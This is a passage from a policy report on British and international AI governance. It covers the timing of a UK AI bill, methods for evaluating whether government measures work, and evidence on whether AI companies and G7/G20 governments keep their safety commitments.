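Burnham was asked about an AI bill at the Liaison Committee and indicated that governments should first agree common international principles. His government has set no date for a bill. Narayan had said in October that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary".

There is a sensible case for this order. Britain is a modest market for American developers, so they might respond to a strict British rule by releasing models there later rather than by changing how they train them. A law written first might also conflict with whatever the G20 agreed. Britain took the same route with internet-connected devices. It worked, but moving from a voluntary code to legal requirements took about six years.

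Narayan's speech also contains an argument for moving sooner. He recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but that these achieved little until Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors in 1833. His point was that a state needs expertise as well as laws. Britain now has the opposite problem with AI, because its AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no legal right to see a model. The inspectors of 1833 had the power to enter a factory.

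A short law could give the institute that right and require developers to report serious incidents. Neither measure needs an agreed threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the EU already has comparable powers over general-purpose models. A British law might also help in the negotiations, since a working system for reporting incidents could give the G20 a starting point, as the British security code did for ETSI.

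The White House might object and again ask American companies to hold back their models. That is a reason to draft the law carefully and consult the Americans early, but a weak reason to wait a year, since the White House has already intervened once when Britain had no such law. Waiting for an international agreement makes more sense for thresholds and speed limits, which Britain could not enforce alone.

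### The timetable

The institute is due to publish details of its proposed standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Other governments will have two weeks at most to study them, and the United States, as host, controls the agenda. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, when its officials can try out wording at the UN's Global Dialogue in New York in May and at the AI summit in Geneva in June. The leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

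Burnham has accepted that the world cannot wait until then to act, and that governments may need to introduce some safeguards earlier. Anthropic's figure for the share of research led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. If change continues at that pace, officials who agree a definition of human control in the spring may have to rewrite it before their leaders meet in Manchester.

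## How to tell whether a government's aim was met

Policy evaluation means finding out whether a government measure achieved its stated aim. Officials do this by tracing the causes and effects that link the resources they spent to the harm they hoped to prevent. An input is a resource, such as the staff and money of Britain's AI Security Institute. An output is what those resources produce, such as a test of a new model. An outcome is the change that follows, such as a developer strengthening a safeguard because the testers got round it. The impact is the long-term result, such as fewer people being harmed by attacks that use the model.

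Any step in the chain may fail to lead to the next. A developer may read the test results and do nothing, or it may fix the weakness and attackers may switch to another company's model. The UK Treasury therefore asks officials to write a "theory of change", explaining why each step should lead to the next and what they are assuming.

Most official claims about AI agreements cover only outputs. After the New Delhi summit, India's IT minister announced how many governments had signed and how much investment companies had promised. After the Chapel Hill meeting, the US commerce secretary announced that "all 20 countries agree". Ministers can count signatures on the day, and they largely control whether there is a text to sign. Outcomes depend on developers, who may not disclose what they have changed. Impact is even harder to measure because the worst harms are rare.

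The British institute's work is one of the few cases with public evidence of an outcome, since OpenAI and Anthropic have described safeguards they changed after its tests. Nobody has shown how many attacks those changes prevented.

### What the British government requires of itself

The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) requires departments to assess the costs, benefits and risks of proposals that involve significant public spending. Each proposal's objectives should be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited, and should ideally describe outcomes. For example, "Conclude a compact by November 2027" describes an output, while "By the end of 2028, every developer of frontier models in the G20 reports serious incidents within three days" describes a change in conduct.

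Officials must also describe "business as usual", meaning what would happen without the proposal. This lets them separate "additionality", the results the policy caused, from "deadweight", the results that would have occurred anyway. If a company had already decided to publish its safety policy before governments asked for one at a summit, the publication is deadweight.

The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the companion guidance on policy evaluation, covers process evaluations, which examine how officials carried out a measure, impact evaluations, which estimate what difference it made, and value-for-money evaluations, which compare its benefits with its costs. To measure impact, researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the measure. The most reliable way to get one is often to apply the measure to a random half of a group, but governments cannot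 randomly choose which countries join an AI agreement. For long-term measures in complex, changing conditions, the guidance suggests "theory-based" methods, in which researchers check each step of the theory of change against the evidence and against other explanations.

According to the Magenta Book, all policies should be evaluated in proportion to their importance, and new, uncertain or high-profile ones should have a substantial evaluation. Frontier AI policy fits that description. But evaluation is compulsory in only a few cases, mainly regulations that ministers must review after a set time. HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes* also tells departments to follow the Magenta Book when they propose spending. A non-binding declaration creates no regulation and costs very little, so a department can probably sign one without planning how to evaluate it. Because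 the £500 million for testing frontier AI and defending public services is spending, it should come with an evaluation plan, a budget for carrying it out and an entry in the Government Evaluation Registry.

The UK's National Audit Office examines departments' spending on Parliament's behalf. Its *Evaluating government spending* (2021) found that the quality of policy evaluation varied significantly between and within departments. The UK government has since tightened its rules for major projects, whose business cases and evaluation plans must now be published, according to its *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan*.

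By law, the auditors cannot question the merits of a policy's objectives. They could ask whether the AI Security Institute can show that its tests led developers to fix weaknesses, but not whether Britain should have passed a law instead of seeking a compact. MPs on select committees can ask both questions, but they need evidence, and a company can withhold it, as Anthropic did when it refused to give a committee chair the full METR report.

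### Have companies kept their promises?

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments. Two researchers independently scored each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

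On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with government. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. Wang and colleagues give two averages for that commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits their account of the individual companies.

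A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret scores the same as one that leaves its weights unprotected. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them make no models that produce either.

A more serious weakness is that the scores don't separate the effect of the commitments from what companies would have done anyway. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but a company that wants customers would do that without a request from the White House. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already matched the commitments better. If so, they would have earned much of their higher score without making the commitments.

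The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because every company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not done so by November 2025. This count does not distinguish vague frameworks from detailed ones.

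*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI, also assessed the frameworks' content. It scored twelve companies against weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard was demanding, but a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

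The SaferAI researchers judged what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. Their benchmark also came from earlier work by several of the same researchers, and other experts might weight the criteria differently.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies, and the best received a C+. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached dangerous limits, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. These pledges concern the strongest promise in the Seoul commitments. A researcher who counted published frameworks in 2025 would have recorded all four companies as keeping their promises. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and its grades rely on reviewers' judgement,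 but anyone can check this finding by comparing the old and new documents.

To find out what happens inside a company, a reviewer needs access to its records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses turning each commitment into "controls", specific procedures that a reviewer can check. A promise to protect model weights might become a rule that two named people must approve every copy. The reviewer could then check a sample of copies for both approvals. The accord that American companies signed in September 2026 provides for outside auditors, who could do such checks if the companies let them see the records and publish their findings.

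### Have governments kept theirs?

Research groups based at the University of Toronto score G7 and G20 members on the pledges their leaders make at summits. Analysts choose a sample of pledges and search public documents and news reports for what each member did afterwards. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the pledge. The analysts average these scores and convert the result to a percentage:

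percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

A group of governments that had started work on every pledge and finished none would therefore score 50%.

*2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) and *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) cover the two latest G7 summits with a final score. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) covers the G20.

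| Summit | Pledges scored | Average | Pledges on AI in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 in Apulia, Italy, 2024 | 20 of 469 | 92% | One, on equal opportunities at work (94%) |
| G7 in Kananaskis, Canada, 2025 | 20 of 148 | 80% | Two, on use by small firms and in energy supply (88% each) |
| G20 in Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | 13 of 174 | 70% | None |

None of the 53 pledges concerned AI safety, so these averages don't show whether governments keep their promises on it. The results also depend heavily on which pledges are chosen. In *G7 France*, Scott counts a record 70 commitments on digital technology at the 2025 summit, about two-thirds of them on AI, yet the sample contains only two on AI.

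The analysts also measure whether a government acted, regardless of the effect. The pledge on small firms was to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs". A government could probably comply by continuing to fund a programme that it set up before the summit and would have funded anyway. The score doesn't measure whether small firms used AI more, or more safely.

The scores are better at showing differences between members and changes over time. Brazil and the European Union scored 92% on the G20's pledges, while the United States scored 27%. The American score on the 2024 G7 pledges fell from 95% in December 2024 to 75% the following May, and President Trump replaced President Biden between those dates. A new government can undo what the previous one did to carry out a pledge, and a single score taken soon after a summit would not show this.

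### Turning one promise into a measurement

In the text of the Paris Call published by the Government of the Netherlands, signatories promise to publish non-sensitive findings from tests of frontier models in a standard format, with a shared public repository. A measurable promise would also need a date and someone in charge of checking, and the signatories specified neither. The table gives one possible way to fill these gaps.

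| Element | Possible choice |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The share of signatory developers' new frontier models with a report in the repository within 30 days of release |
| Baseline | The share of the frontier models they released in the year before the Paris Call for which someone published the same information, in any format |
| Date | The year ending 9 November 2028, which leaves time to agree a format first |
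| Data source | The repository, which researchers compare with the developers' own release announcements |
| Comparison | The same two shares for Google and Meta, which did not sign |

The standard format does not exist yet, so a baseline that counts the reports using it would be zero, and a single report would look like progress. Agreeing on the format may take a while, because experts from the Network could not agree how flexible a report template should be, according to UK AISI, the British testing institute. For the baseline, researchers could instead look for the information that any useful report would contain, such as which version of the model the testers examined, what access they had and what they found. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) already includes some of this information. For example, it describes how OpenAI gave outside testers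 early versions of GPT-5 and the terms on which they could publish.

The word "non-sensitive" could let a developer publish nothing by calling all its results sensitive. The indicator therefore counts models rather than findings, and a model with no report counts against the developer. A report could follow the Canadian institute's advice on secrecy, which UK AISI summarised, by saying that experts tested whether the model helps with biological weapons and describing roughly how, without printing the questions.

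Comparing the signatories with Google and Meta tests whether any change would have happened without the Paris Call. In an invented example, the signatories release 20 frontier models before the Paris Call and 20 after it, and publish reports on 8 of the first 20 and 14 of the second. Google and Meta release 10 in each period and publish reports on 3 before and 5 after.

| | Before | After | Change |
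|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Google and Meta | 30% | 50% | +20 points |

If the signatories would otherwise have followed the same trend as Google and Meta, the Paris Call accounts for 30 − 20 = 10 points, or two of the 14 reports. This method, called "difference-in-differences", removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, which may include California's law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks.

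The comparison covers so few models that one more report from Google in the second period would have raised its group's share by 30 points and reduced the estimated effect to zero. The signatories may also have joined because they already planned to publish more, which would make the effect look too large. If Google adopted the new format because its customers had come to expect it, the effect would look too small. Researchers would therefore also need to interview the people who decide what to publish and check whether company documents from the time mention the Paris Call.

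Even a reliable increase would show only that developers had published more. To find out whether the reports made anyone safer, researchers would have to record what happened next, such as a developer fixing a weakness or a hospital choosing a different model.

### The nine cases compared

| Instrument | Who is bound | Who checks | What is known of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Recommendation (2019) | Nobody in law; adherents accept an expectation to do their best | A committee of the same governments | Its definition of an AI system became EU law; its effect on developers is unclear |
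| Hiroshima code and reporting framework (2023, 2025) | Nobody | OECD staff check that reports are complete, not that they are true | Some participants say that reporting clarified who was responsible for what |
| AI summits, including the Seoul commitments (2023 to 2026) | Nobody in law; companies made public promises | Outside researchers | Twelve of 20 companies had published frameworks by late 2025; four developers have since weakened pledges to pause |
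| Government institutes and their joint tests (since 2023) | Nobody, although the EU can demand access to models | The institutes compare one another's results | A shared testing guide; developers fixed some weaknesses after British and American tests |
| ETSI standard on AI security (2025) | Firms that adopt it or accept it in a contract | Auditors and customers | European standards bodies had to adopt it by September 2026; nobody has measured its effect on attacks |
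| Council of Europe treaty and UN bodies (2024, 2025) | For the treaty, states that ratify it, once it is in force; for the UN bodies, nobody | For the treaty, national oversight bodies and a conference of the parties | The treaty is not in force; the UN panel has published one report |
| G20 statement and Carolina Principles (2026) | Nobody | No dedicated body | None known yet |
| Call for Control and Paris Call (2026) | Nobody in law | Nobody yet | None known yet |
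| Manchester Compact (proposed 2026) | Nobody yet | Undecided | No agreed text |

A text marked "None known" may still have had an effect. An official may have used the Carolina Principles to stop a proposed rule, or a developer may have built a shutdown mechanism sooner because of the Paris Call, without anyone outside hearing of it. The Hiroshima process has the most systematic public record of what companies say they do, but Brookings recommends stronger verification. Without it, readers can mistake a full repository for stronger evidence than it is.

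### Are vague texts written so that they cannot fail?

Critics often suspect that governments choose vague wording so that nobody can prove they broke a promise. Stanciuc reported a mild version of this, CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call lacks teeth. The summit scores give the suspicion some support. In 2024 the G7 promised to work to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work", and scored 94%. The lowest score in the 2025 sample, 31%, was for a pledge to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, and it is easy to check whether members produced one.

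But governments that decide by consensus can sometimes agree on a figure and a deadline, and meet both. At the 2024 summit, G7 leaders promised to make about $50 billion in loans available to Ukraine by the end of the year, and Rudolph and MacKellar gave every member full marks. A few pledges like this are not enough to establish a rule.

The usual defence of vague wording is that governments have to agree on the text. IEJ's *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026), a South African study of the G20's 2025 declaration, describes a trade-off between ambition and agreement when decisions require consensus. The Paris summit statement of 2025 shows how little precision some governments will accept. Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* criticised its "hazy goals", such as making AI trustworthy, and pointed out that the United States would not sign even these.

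This defence works well for the OECD and the G20, where one government can block a text. It is weaker for the Paris Call, because a government or company that disliked a stricter version could have declined to sign without stopping the others. The vague wording gained signatures, but the organisers could have accepted fewer. Companies writing their own safety frameworks do not need anyone else's agreement, yet the SaferAI researchers found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Some of that caution is reasonable when the science is unsettled, but the need for consensus cannot explain it.

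Outsiders can rarely prove why a drafter chose a phrase, but they can more easily see whether governments later make a promise more precise. The G7 made the Hiroshima code somewhat more precise when it asked the OECD to turn it into a questionnaire. The ministers who promised shared risk thresholds in Seoul have not done the same for that promise.

A government can also set its own indicators, which no other country can veto. Before negotiations on the Manchester Compact finish, for example, Britain could record how many serious incidents developers now report to it and how long they take to report them. The Magenta Book advises officials to plan such data collection before a measure begins, because a baseline may be impossible to reconstruct later. If Britain starts counting only after leaders sign in November 2027, a rise in recorded reports the following year could mean that developers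 had become more open or only that Britain had begun keeping records.
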